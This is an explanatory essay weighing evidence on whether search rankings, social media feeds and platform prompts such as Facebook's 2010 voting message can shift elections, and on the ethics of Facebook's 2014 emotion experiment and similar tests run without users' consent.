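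In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate them by showing everyone a first page of ten results, five on each side. The 364 participants had mild opinions on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. The most slanted ranking put all five results for one side first, and the least slanted mixed the two sides. The researchers published their plan before collecting any data.

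Reading the search results changed the opinions of 70% of participants by at least one point on a seven-point scale. But the average size of the change did not differ significantly between more and less slanted rankings (P = 0.19). The researchers calculated that their data were more than eight times as likely if the ranking made no difference as if it did. They conclude that order effects probably don't explain the search engine manipulation effect (SEME).

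The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the main test used only the size of each person's shift, so a one-point move towards the favoured side counted the same as a one-point move away. Draws and colleagues had planned to include direction, but dropped it because half the rankings favoured each side and the shifts would have cancelled out. They could have avoided this by counting moves towards whichever side the ranking favoured as positive.

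In the researchers' own averages for the most slanted rankings, people who saw the supporting pages first became 0.50 points more supportive, and people who saw the opposing pages first became 0.17 points less supportive, a gap of 0.67 points (P = 0.01). The gap was 0.17 points with moderately slanted rankings and 0.02 with the least slanted. It shrank as the slant decreased, as it would if ranking had a real effect. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and it was one of several, so the result needs to be replicated.

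The rest of the evidence favours exposure. In the most slanted rankings, supporting pages made up 74% of the supporting and opposing pages people clicked on when they were listed first, and 32% when they were listed last. People who clicked on more supporting pages became more supportive (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who clicked on equal numbers of pages from each side, which side the ranking favoured made no difference, but that group is too small to rule out a modest effect.

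So rankings probably influence people mainly by affecting what they read. This narrows the claim about SEME without refuting it. Reordering a balanced page of results may have little effect, while filling the first page with one side can have a substantial effect, and most people never look at the second page. A company that wanted to influence voters would then need a fairly blunt method, which an outsider who could see the same results would be more likely to detect. Epstein and Li list the experiment by Draws and colleagues among those that "partially or fully replicated" SEME, which is a generous description because the experiment's planned test found no effect.

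Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*. American volunteers gave their opinion on a controversial question, saw up to ten results in the most or least lopsided order possible, and gave their opinion again. Over 225 trials with real web pages, the slant did not predict people's final opinions (P = 0.25), but it did in the 99 trials in which someone clicked at least one result (P = 0.04).

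This makes sense if reading changes minds. But people chose whether to click, and the evidence from those who did is barely statistically significant. A bigger problem for the search engine manipulation effect (SEME) is that in over half the trials, nobody opened a single page, even though participants in a Kadoodle experiment were told to research the candidates, which ordinary users often don't do.

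Ordinary users also choose their own search terms, which Kadoodle did not allow. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found across 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, that people's existing beliefs influence what they type, and that search engines then return narrow results to match. This limits how much a search changes anyone's mind. Someone who searches for a candidate's scandals will mostly read about scandals, and a company would have to override the search to show them something else.

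The newest test replaced the list of links with an AI search tool. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Biased information strongly affected people's attitudes to the system, but had a weaker effect on those who had already heard of it. Prior knowledge seems to protect people here, as it did in India.

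### The claim about the 2016 election

Whether a search company could shift votes and whether one has are separate questions. Epstein has estimated that biased Google results may have shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. After Trump tweeted that Google had "manipulated" between 2.6 million and 16 million votes, Kruzel (2019) traced the estimate for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*.

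For a paper that Epstein put online in 2017, he and his colleagues recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, and collected their election-related searches for the 25 days before the vote. They then paid people on a crowdsourcing website to judge whether the results were biased. On average, the raters thought the results favoured Clinton. From this, Epstein estimated that between 2.6 million and 10.4 million votes might have shifted.

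Experts told Kruzel that the method could not support such a number. Ryan Singel, of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, objected that the researchers had never defined a biased result and had simply asked strangers for their impressions. The researchers had also discarded Gmail users' searches after finding those results less biased, and suggested that Google might have identified these users and sent them neutral results. Singel called this "equally laughable and sad". It is a bad way to treat data because it treats evidence against the hypothesis as a reason for suspicion.

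Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms and the media at Northwestern University, said that the paper didn't give enough information to check how Epstein got from 95 people to millions of votes. The experiments offer only a rough comparison. At the rate found in India, changing 2.6 million votes would take about 73 million undecided voters, more than half of everyone who voted in 2016. At the rate found among Americans judging Australian politicians, it would take 14 million, but American voters were already familiar with Clinton and Trump. Epstein could reply that people searched many times during the campaign, but real results were presumably much less one-sided than Kadoodle's.

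Epstein, who had supported Clinton, rejected Trump's version of the claim. He told Kruzel, "I have never said that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election". A ranking can favour a candidate without anyone at the company intending it. But Epstein's clarification only concerns motive and doesn't support the claimed number of votes. Google called the claim debunked and said it had "never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". PolitiFact rated Trump's statement false.

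An outsider can check part of Google's denial by examining its rankings. In October 2023, Ziems and colleagues tested 452 questions on controversial subjects, using a scale from 0 for the most balanced order of a set of pages to 1 for the most lopsided. Google scored 0.63, slightly more balanced than seven other search systems, which scored between 0.64 and 0.67. The scale measures whether one side of a question comes first, not which side, so it can't show whether Google favours a party. An audit of rankings also can't show that votes changed. To show that, a search company would have to vary its real results at random and compare the groups' votes, as Facebook did with turnout in 2010. Voting records show who voted but not for whom, so even Google would have to rely on what people said about their votes.

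## When does a small average effect add up to a large result?

The case for alarm depends on multiplying a small effect by a very large number of people, a point that Bond and colleagues make at the start of their paper. The arithmetic is sound, but the answer means something only under certain conditions:

- The effect is real and about as large as the estimate.
- It pushes most people in the same direction.
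- It lasts until it matters, which in an election means until people vote.
- Nothing cancels it, such as a rival's message or people getting used to the prompt.
- The outcome turns on a margin narrow enough for the total to cover.

### A prompt for one side only

Suppose a platform's users include 5 million eligible voters in one state, split evenly between two candidates. The platform shows them all a prompt that raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, the estimate for Facebook's 2010 message. About 19,500 more people vote, but each candidate gets half of those votes, so the margin barely changes.

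If the platform shows the prompt only to one candidate's supporters, that candidate gains 2,500,000 × 0.0039 = 9,750 votes and the other gains none. With the published standard error of 0.17 points, the 95% interval runs from about 1,400 to 18,000 votes. (With an error of 0.20, which fits the experiment's other figures better, it starts at roughly zero.)

George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. An effect of about 0.02 percentage points on 2.5 million people would produce that many votes, so even the low end of the published interval would be enough.

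The 340,000 votes attributed to Facebook's message are a poor match for the 537-vote margin in Florida in 2000, the usual comparison, because they are a national total. Florida casts about one in 18 of the country's votes, so its share of the 340,000 would be about 19,000, divided between both parties. If those votes split 51 to 49, the margin would change by about 380. The total would be dangerous only if the message were shown selectively, such as mainly to one party's supporters.

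The figure of 9,750 also assumes that every supporter opens the site that day and that the platform knows whom each person supports. Without those assumptions,

net votes = N × r × e × (2a − 1),

where N is the number of people the platform takes for supporters, r is the share of them who open the site, e is the effect of the prompt and a is the share whose politics the platform has guessed correctly. The last term is there because each wrong guess brings out voters for the other side, and they cancel out an equal number of the right ones.

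| Share who open the site | Share of correct guesses | Net votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9,750 |
| 60% | 100% | 5,850 |
| 60% | 80% | 3,510 |
| 60% | 60% | 1,170 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |

So a platform that guesses moderately well could still have decided Florida. But 9,750 votes is only a third of a percentage point in a state where 3 million people vote, and 3,510 is about a tenth of a point. Florida was also picked in hindsight. With only 537 votes separating the candidates, almost anything that affected a few thousand voters could have decided the result. A company could not have known in advance which state would be that close, though it could have prompted one side's voters in every state at little extra cost.

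Florida's 2000 vote was part of a presidential election. When Facebook repeated its experiment in the 2012 presidential election, the adjusted effect was 0.24 percentage points across everyone assigned to the message, which would produce 6,000 votes instead of 9,750. If prompts do spread between friends, some of the benefit would also go to the other side, because not all of a person's friends share their politics.

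### Multiplying the mistakes

Multiplying the estimated effect by a large number of people also multiplies any error in the estimate. If the 0.39-point estimate is off by 0.1 points, the estimated number of votes is off by 2,500, nearly five times Florida's margin. A larger sample doesn't reduce *bias*, an error that pushes the estimate in the same direction however many people take part. The phone notification could have caused this kind of error in 2012. A bias of 0.02 points would be almost impossible to detect in such an experiment, but it would change the estimated number of votes by 500.

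Sceptics have the same difficulty, because to show that a prompt could not have decided Florida, an experiment would have to rule out effects as small as 0.02 points. That requires a standard error of about 0.01 points, and so about 50 million people in each group. A trial of ordinary size that finds no effect can rule out a platform moving voters by several points, but not the much smaller effects that could decide the closest elections.

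The best-known real example of a small average effect adding up comes from DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect*, which studied how the conservative television channel affected voting after its launch in 1996. Local cable companies added the channel at different times, partly because of when each had signed a contract, and by 2000 it was available in about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in the study. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in comparable towns without the channel. Voting trends in the two groups had been similar before the channel existed, which makes it more likely that Fox News caused the difference.

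For Florida, DellaVigna and Kaplan multiplied the share of the population with access to the channel by the middle of their estimates and by the number of votes cast:

0.328 × 0.0055 × 5,963,110 = 10,757 votes.

Epstein and Robertson quote this figure in their paper on search rankings. It counts votes that move from one candidate to the other, so the margin would have changed by twice as much, about 21,500 votes. Repeating the calculation behind this figure with the intervals around their two main estimates gives a shift of anywhere from about 2,300 to 19,000 votes.

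The range would be wider still if it included choices about the analysis. In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect. They had counted every town equally regardless of size, included several hundred towns with unreliable data, and left out four states. Counting towns equally lowers the estimate by 0.3 points, and including the unreliable data lowers it by another 0.2. In Florida, those two choices account for nearly 9,800 of the 10,757 votes.

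Both choices are reasonable, because weighting towns by their votes gives a better picture of the average voter, and a town where only some households could get Fox News is a poor test of the channel. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) later confirmed the approximate size of the effect with new data. So Fox News probably shifted more than 537 votes in Florida, but the figure of 10,757 is far more precise than the evidence supports.

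### What rivals do to the total

Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels. Ten extra channels reduced it by 0.19 points in one version of the analysis and by 0.13 in another, though the second figure is not statistically significant.

This gives only limited support to Epstein and Robertson's worry about a search engine without rivals. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that people with more channels may have watched less Fox News, in which case rival reporting corrected nothing. Viewers in every town could also get CNN and the main networks, so the study compares towns with some competition to towns with more, and any estimate for a place with only one source of news would be a guess.

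The effect did not fade in the next four years. Towns that had Fox News by 2000 moved a further 0.2 points towards the Republicans by 2004, a change too small to distinguish from zero. But their residents could watch the channel throughout, and its audience was growing, so this suggests that the effect lasts while people keep watching, not that it would last if they stopped. Martin and Yurukoglu found that the effect on presidential elections grew between 2000 and 2008, as more people watched and the channel became more conservative.

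Fox News also raised the Republican vote in Senate elections by about 0.7 points, including in races it hardly covered. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that it caused a general ideological shift as well as changing viewers' opinions of particular candidates. That is closer to value shaping than anything in the Facebook or search experiments. But the shift took years of round-the-clock broadcasting, and the evidence for it still comes from votes. Part of the effect may have come from conservatives who had stayed at home in earlier elections, and their values need not have changed.

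### Do small effects matter at scale?

Psychologists have had a similar argument about their whole field. In *Small Effects*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argue that most of what people think and do has many causes, so we should expect any one cause to have a small effect. They think that journals that demand large effects encourage researchers to exaggerate, and that some small effects have serious consequences once they build up over time or across many people.

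In a reply, *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should not simply assume that small effects add up. They want evidence, or at least an argument that could be proved wrong, because they fear researchers will otherwise use scale to excuse any result, however tiny. They also warn that in a large enough set of psychological data everything correlates with everything else, which they call "crud". Crud is a serious problem for surveys but much less so for the Facebook experiments, because random assignment removes most of those background correlations.

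Götz and colleagues use aspirin to show that a small effect can save many lives, since its correlation with avoiding a heart attack is only about 0.03. Primbs and colleagues reply that aspirin is like a bulletproof vest. Wearing one hardly changes the risk of death across the whole population, because very few people get shot, but it greatly reduces the risk for those who do. They argue that aspirin likewise helps a few people a lot and the rest not at all, whereas psychologists seldom study groups in which most people could not benefit.

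The voting experiment is an exception, and their objection counts in its favour. Facebook included everyone who opened the site, even people who had already voted or would have voted anyway. An average effect of 0.39 points means that about one person in 250 voted who otherwise would not have. Similarly, Fox News's half-point effect across a town means that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending mostly on how one counts a viewer.

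Votes also add up differently from moods. An election gives a full term of office to a candidate who leads by one vote, so a few thousand extra votes can change the lives of everyone in the country. There is no similar threshold when a million people each write one fewer cheerful word. The total that Kramer and colleagues calculated would matter if, say, the effect pushed some already depressed people into a crisis, but that would need separate evidence. Values are probably somewhere in between, since a slight change in how much each citizen cares about privacy has no immediate result but could eventually change a law.

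In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues offer a more practical way to settle such disputes. They ask researchers to name what would enlarge an effect outside the study and what would shrink it, and to explain why one should outweigh the other. An effect can grow through repetition or when one person's behaviour spreads to others. It can shrink when people get used to a message, push back against it, or drift back to where they started. When Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked up the 48 papers that had cited Götz and colleagues, 31 had done so to defend the importance of some effect, and none had considered a reason why it might not matter.

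Their example of an effect that spreads is Facebook's voting message, an awkward choice because the votes gained through friends are the least certain part of that study. Nobody has tested whether people would get used to the message. A reminder that works once every two years might do nothing if it appeared every day, which would limit how far a company could make up for a small effect by repeating it.

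### Eight months of advertising

Critics have long complained that field experiments on political advertising test too small a dose. One pollster compared them to feeding people a single potato chip and then testing their health. The trial by Aggarwal and colleagues is the best answer so far because it tested a much larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, showed its advertisements an average of 754 times to each voter it could find online in five closely contested states, and withheld them from a random group of about 288,000.

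Average turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, though the fall is no larger than its standard error. The 0.7-point gap between the groups is statistically significant (P = 0.036), but the researchers decided to compare people by their predicted support for Trump after seeing data on early voting, where the gap was widest. They were open about the change, which they made because party registration was missing for most people, but it still makes the result less convincing than the P value alone would make it.

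Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reran the analysis and got the same results. With a different statistical method, they also found a significant effect on average turnout. They don't think this undermines the original paper, but whether the average effect is statistically significant depends on the method.

The trial included about 523,000 people leaning towards Biden and 513,000 leaning towards Trump. If all of them had seen the programme, the estimates imply about 2,100 extra voters in the first group and 1,500 fewer in the second. These figures overstate Biden's gain, because the first group scored 30 to 40 on a scale of support for Trump. If a score of 35 means a 35% chance of backing him, about a third of the extra voters would have voted for Trump. Biden's net gain would then be around 1,100 votes across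 five states, not counting anyone the advertisements persuaded to switch.

The programme cost $2.68 for each of its 3.3 million targeted voters, so an extra vote from someone leaning towards Biden cost about $670, even without counting the money spent on everybody else. Primbs and colleagues suggest judging an effect against its cost, and by that test the advertisements did badly. A platform pays almost nothing to show its own prompt, so an effect too small to justify a campaign's spending could still be worthwhile for Facebook.

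The number of people reached can also be misleading. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues estimate in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023) that at least 32 million American users could have seen posts from Russian accounts in the eight months before the 2016 election. But among the 1,496 survey respondents whose feeds they examined, 1% accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for nearly all. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents, and most of those Republicans presumably needed no persuading. In the month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

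Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in opinions or votes. Their study was not an experiment and was too small to detect a shift of a fraction of a point, but it does show why the average effect should not be multiplied by 32 million. A platform would not have this problem, since it can put a message at the top of the page for everyone it chooses.

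### Changing the whole feed

Around the 2020 election, academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments that changed much more than a single message. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users of both sites a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic ranking. Users spent less time on the sites and saw a different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the project reduced posts from sources that shared a user's politics, or removed posts that friends had reshared. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

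In the experiment that took people off Facebook altogether, those who left reported fewer votes for Trump, relative to Biden, than those who stayed. The difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it justifies little more than another experiment.

Critics of the Meta studies object that the company had emergency measures in force around the election to limit misinformation, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one. If the measures had reduced misinformation in that feed, replacing it would have made less difference than at other times. This limits the results to an unusual few months, though it doesn't make them wrong. It also shows how much outside researchers depend on a company not to change its product during a study.

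These experiments also could not have detected an effect like that of the 2010 message. With 10,000 people in each group, an effect on voting would have to reach about 1.4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. In the invented state, an effect of that size on one side's supporters would amount to 35,000 votes. Each experiment also changed only a few people's feeds and left everyone else's the same. If a company changed everyone's feed, politicians and newspapers might write different things, and no comparison between individual users could measure that.

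A newer experiment on X did find political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They didn't need the company's help because X lets users choose between the two. Nearly 5,000 people finished the study.

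Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. Users who switched were 5.5 points more likely than those who kept the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable (interval from 0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party did not change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no political effect.

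Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why turning the algorithm on had an effect but turning it off did not. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept seeing their posts even in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. If this explanation is right, the Meta studies may have missed the algorithm's effect because it had already happened before researchers turned the algorithm off.

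The explanation is unproven because, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that also make them easier to influence. A small sample, at least, does not explain why switching the algorithmic feed off had no effect, since that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

The total effect depends on which people these results apply to. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. If X moved all such users to the algorithmic feed, the 5.5-point effect would average about 1.3 points across all its active users. The effect would be larger if the other 76% had shifted in the same way when they first used the algorithmic feed, but the experiment began too late to measure that. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with almost none among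 Democrats, so an overall average doesn't describe either group well.

Even so, a change in whom people follow, unlike a reminder to vote, can keep influencing them after the company has stopped doing anything, because they have rebuilt part of their own feeds. That makes such a change more relevant to value shaping than a one-day prompt, and so does the shift in which issues people thought most important. But the researchers measured opinions at the end of the seven weeks and not again later. Attachment to a party and hostility toward its opponents, which tend to last longest, did not change.

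## Was it wrong to experiment on users without asking them?

The volunteers in the X study knew they were taking part in research, but the people whose News Feeds Facebook altered for the emotion study did not. When that study was published in 2014, the public argued far more about this than about the results. Critics have a good case that someone outside the company should have reviewed the experiment before it ran. Their case that Facebook needed every user's permission is weaker, because university review boards sometimes waive that requirement, and one did so for the 2010 voting message.

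### The reaction in 2014

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the emotion paper online on 2 June 2014. "Global outrage and protest" followed, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (2014), and Hancock, the senior academic author, needed police protection.

*Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post by the law professor James Grimmelmann on the blog The Laboratorium, collects what the people involved said next. Kramer, replying for Facebook, wrote that the team had altered feeds "very minimally", for about one user in 2,500 and only for a week. He also wrote that Facebook had improved its internal reviews since 2012 and would learn from the reaction. Cornell explained in a statement why its review board had not examined the experiment. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, filed a complaint with the US consumer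 regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, which does not appear to have ruled on it publicly.

In its 22 July issue, PNAS printed an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

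### How the experiment escaped outside review

In the United States, a federal policy called the Common Rule protects research participants. It usually requires informed consent, a chance to opt out, and approval by an institutional review board (IRB). But the rule did not bind Facebook, as Relias Media's *Special Report* explains, because the company received no federal research funding and was not seeking approval for a drug or medical device.

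PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule even where the law doesn't. Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in a single sentence, writing that all users agree to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". That stretches the term a long way, because informed consent means agreeing after being told what the research involves, and people who accept a policy when they join a website haven't been told about an experiment that somebody designs years later.

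The journal also requires approval from the authors' IRB. The authors told PNAS that Cornell's board had decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Cornell's public explanation was slightly different. It said the board had concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" because he had seen only results and never the users' data. The experiment was over by then, so its subjects were already "beyond protecting", as *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* puts it.

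The psychologist Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, seems to have believed that Cornell had approved the study. She told one reporter that she had been worried about the ethics too, but that the authors had reported IRB approval and the journal "should not second-guess the relevant IRB". She told another that the approval was for a "pre-existing dataset". According to Cornell, its board thought there was nothing for it to review, so it gave no approval.

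Grimmelmann's collection also shows that the accounts of who did what don't match. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with analysing the data. Cornell said that Hancock and Guillory had taken part in "initial discussions", analysed the results and helped write the paper. If Hancock and Guillory helped design the experiment, it is harder to treat them as recipients of somebody else's finished data.

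Still, Cornell may well have followed the rules. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar who became the study's best-known defender, agreed that federal policy did not require a review, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University: We didn't review Facebook's mood manipulation experiment*. Experts who spoke to Relias Media called the question a grey area. If Meyer is right, the fault lies in the rules, which let a company run an experiment that no outsider reviews and let university researchers publish it on the grounds that they didn't collect the data.

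Walsh (2019), in *Experiments in Social Media*, suggests closing this gap by requiring researchers who want to use data from a past experiment to first get either the subjects' consent or a waiver from an IRB. Under that rule, Cornell's board could not have concluded that there was nothing to review.

### What the voting and search researchers did

Fowler submitted the 2010 voting experiment to the institutional review board at the University of California, San Diego, in July of that year and asked it to waive consent. The board agreed. Walsh, a computer scientist who obtained the application from Fowler, accepts only one of the four reasons Fowler gave for the waiver.

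| Reason given for waiving consent | Walsh's response |
|---|---|
| The risk is minimal, and mainly one of lost confidentiality | The experiment might change the result of an election |
| Users already grant Facebook the right to run such studies | The terms are too general for any IRB to accept as consent |
| With so many people, asking would be extremely costly | Websites get consent to cookies with one click |
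| Asking might change how people respond | This is reasonable |

The emotion paper also relied on Facebook's terms, but Kramer and colleagues presented them as consent, and no board judged that claim. Fowler cited the terms as one reason for not seeking consent and left an independent board to judge whether that was good enough.

On the day of the experiment, two races for the Vermont House of Representatives were each decided by a single vote, and in both a female Democrat beat a male Republican. Facebook's users were disproportionately young and female, so Walsh argues that a message sent to everyone could have helped the Democrats win. If 1,000 people in such a district saw the message, an effect of 0.39 percentage points would bring out about four extra voters. If those voters split 60 to 40, the Democrat would gain slightly less than one vote. The message could therefore have decided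 either race, as could many other small influences that day. But with thousands of contests taking place at once, the board could have foreseen that a few would be this close.

The voting message nevertheless caused much less anger than the emotion study. It was in plain view, as Walsh notes, and most people approve of voting but not of making strangers sadder.

Jones and colleagues report that the San Diego board also approved the 2012 repeat. Users knew little about it at the time. Facebook had announced that people would be able to share that they had voted, but many never saw the button. Two years later, the company told Micah Sifry, a reporter for Mother Jones, that some users had been in a comparison group, others had logged in at the wrong time, and software faults had hidden the button from many more. Facebook insisted that it had chosen people at random and favoured no party. Sifry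 replied that even an evenly spread reminder probably helped Barack Obama, because women, young people and city dwellers were more likely to use Facebook.

Sifry also described a test that was much more like the emotion study. In the three months before the 2012 election, Facebook moved news stories shared by friends to the top of the feeds of 1.9 million users, without telling them. Among occasional users who answered a survey afterwards, reported turnout was more than 67%, compared with 64% for those whose feeds Facebook hadn't changed. That difference is about eight times the effect of the 2010 message, but it relies on self-reports, and some people who clicked "I Voted" in 2010 hadn't voted. After Sifry asked about the experiment, Facebook took down a video of a lecture describing it, saying it wanted to protect the findings until the researcher could publish them.

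This test reached nearly three times as many people as the emotion study, lasted about 13 times as long, and took place just before a presidential election, but it never caused a comparable scandal. Public anger seems to have depended less on how much Facebook had done in secret than on whether a paper had stated plainly that the company had changed people's emotions.

Epstein and Robertson avoided most of these problems in their search experiments. They obtained consent and IRB approval, and explained why their trials could not sway an election. The Australian election was already over, and the Indian trial was small and split its slanted rankings among three candidates. Participants' consent was incomplete because nobody told them the rankings were slanted, but they had at least chosen to be in a study.

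### Should Facebook have asked?

Critics of the emotion study object that Facebook took away people's chance to refuse, and they worry about users who were already unwell. The paper mentions no attempt to exclude people who were depressed. Facebook left some friends' cheerful posts out of the feeds of roughly 155,000 of the people who posted that week. If one in a thousand of them was in a fragile state, that is 155 people. The average effect on what people wrote was tiny, but a few of them could still have been badly affected. No harm has been shown, but nobody seems to have checked for it.

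Asking people in advance would probably have spoiled the experiment, since people who know a company is hiding cheerful posts may write differently. That is a reason to consider waiving consent, but it doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't have told people afterwards. Walsh recommends contacting participants directly after a study, especially when they never knew about it. Walsh also thinks a board reviewing the emotion study might have required a check on participants' well-being.

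The best-known defence is *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, a 2015 New York Times opinion piece by Meyer and Chabris. They call the outrage misguided and blame "a kind of moral illusion". Companies change their products all the time without knowing how the changes will affect people, and hardly anyone demands to be asked first. But when a company gives the new version to only some of its users and compares them with the rest, people complain of being treated as guinea pigs. This comparison is called an A/B test, and Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, calls the mistake the A/B illusion.

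*The Obligation To Experiment* (Ko, Mou and Matias, 2016) gives an example of what can go wrong when a platform doesn't test a policy first. In 2012 Instagram made hashtags that promoted eating disorders unsearchable, and charities and journalists were understandably pleased. Four years later, researchers at Georgia Tech found that communities that got around the ban received 15% more comments and 30% more likes afterwards. Instagram might have discovered this in weeks if it had tried the ban on some users first.

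The same argument applies to Facebook, whose researchers wanted to test the concern that friends' cheerful posts make readers unhappy. If the ordinary feed might be harming users, it is odd to condemn Facebook for investigating whether it was.

However, this argument only shows that people are inconsistent if they accept an untested change but reject a test of it. They could fix this by objecting to both. Someone who thinks users have a right to know how a company orders their feeds will want to be told about a permanent change as well as an experiment. The argument is also strongest when the company might really adopt the version it is testing. There is no sign that Facebook was thinking of hiding cheerful posts from everyone, although the paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are "more engaging", which sounds like ordinary product research. The argument is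 weaker still if the company tests something mainly for its own benefit, because users then bear the risk with no prospect of a better product.

Some defenders of the study were more worried about the effects of the outcry. One expert told Relias Media that it could "drive research underground and make it more secretive". Facebook removed the lecture video a few months later, which suggests the worry was reasonable.

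### Do people object to the test or to what it tests?

Meyer and colleagues (2019) tested whether the A/B illusion exists in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which reports 16 studies with 5,873 people, covering nine areas including health care and education. One group judged a policy that an organisation would apply to everyone, another judged an alternative policy, and a third judged an experiment comparing the two. People often approved of either policy but disapproved of the experiment.

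Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a flaw in this comparison. Suppose 30% of people would object to a feed with fewer cheerful posts, and a different 30% would object to one with fewer sad posts. An experiment that includes both changes would then have 60% against it, even if nobody minds experiments as such. The right comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the change they like less.

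Each participant in the original studies had rated only one thing, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate that lower rating. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, measured the correlation between the two ratings, and used it to pair up the original participants. The aversion to experiments disappeared in the seven scenarios they reanalysed, where the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less popular policy.

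The aversion to experiments remained in two medical scenarios, but Dietvorst and colleagues thought the wording caused it. In one, a hospital director uses either posters or badges to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Readers learn only from the description of the experiment that the director has both and is giving each doctor just one, which makes the director seem willing to risk patients' lives to save the cost of some posters. In the other, a doctor tries two blood pressure drugs on different patients, and readers may reasonably wonder whether that is legal.

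Heck, Chabris and colleagues, including Meyer, answered the statistical criticism in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020) by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. Some people still objected only to the experiment. But Dietvorst and colleagues had already pointed out that this design would not fix misleading scenarios.

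Later work has not settled the matter. In 2023 Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, then ran six new versions and concluded that the aversion "is neither generalizable nor robust". In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the new versions had changed too many things at once, including the length of the descriptions and the number of questions, and that some measures in those versions did show the aversion. The fairest reading is that some people dislike some tests of policies they would accept, and that their reaction depends heavily on how researchers describe the tests.

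That is a weak basis for calling the anger at Facebook an illusion. Dietvorst and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that people disliked what the company did to its users and would have disliked it just as much if it had done the same to everyone. They say the same of the dating site OkCupid, which told some pairs of users that they were a good match when its algorithm had predicted the opposite, something few people would accept as a policy.

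None of these studies isolates secrecy, which was the main complaint in 2014. Surveys suggest that secrecy matters to people. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, reports that nearly 40% of users care most about transparency when judging social media experiments. Fewer chose any other factor, including the research's purpose and effects. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* asked 499 people to rate four published experiments and found differences between groups. It warns that such research could further polarise attitudes to science, because conservatives feel more targeted by academics.

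### What changed after 2014

In October 2014, Facebook announced new research practices. *Facebook Announces New Research Policies* (Meyer, 2014) describes them as a response to the outrage. An internal panel would look more closely at studies of sensitive subjects such as emotion. The company didn't promise to let outsiders approve its experiments or to ask users first.

Facebook also stopped experimenting with its election reminder, at least for November 2014. *Facebook Has Its Own Get-Out-the-Vote Message* (2014), in the New York Times, reported that roughly 100 million Americans would see the same message. Mother Jones pointed out that outsiders had to rely on Facebook's own account of this.

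In 2019, US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer proposed the DETOUR Act, which would have required large platforms to get users' informed consent before running psychological experiments on them, and to set up independent boards to review the experiments. They reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but none of the three bills passed.

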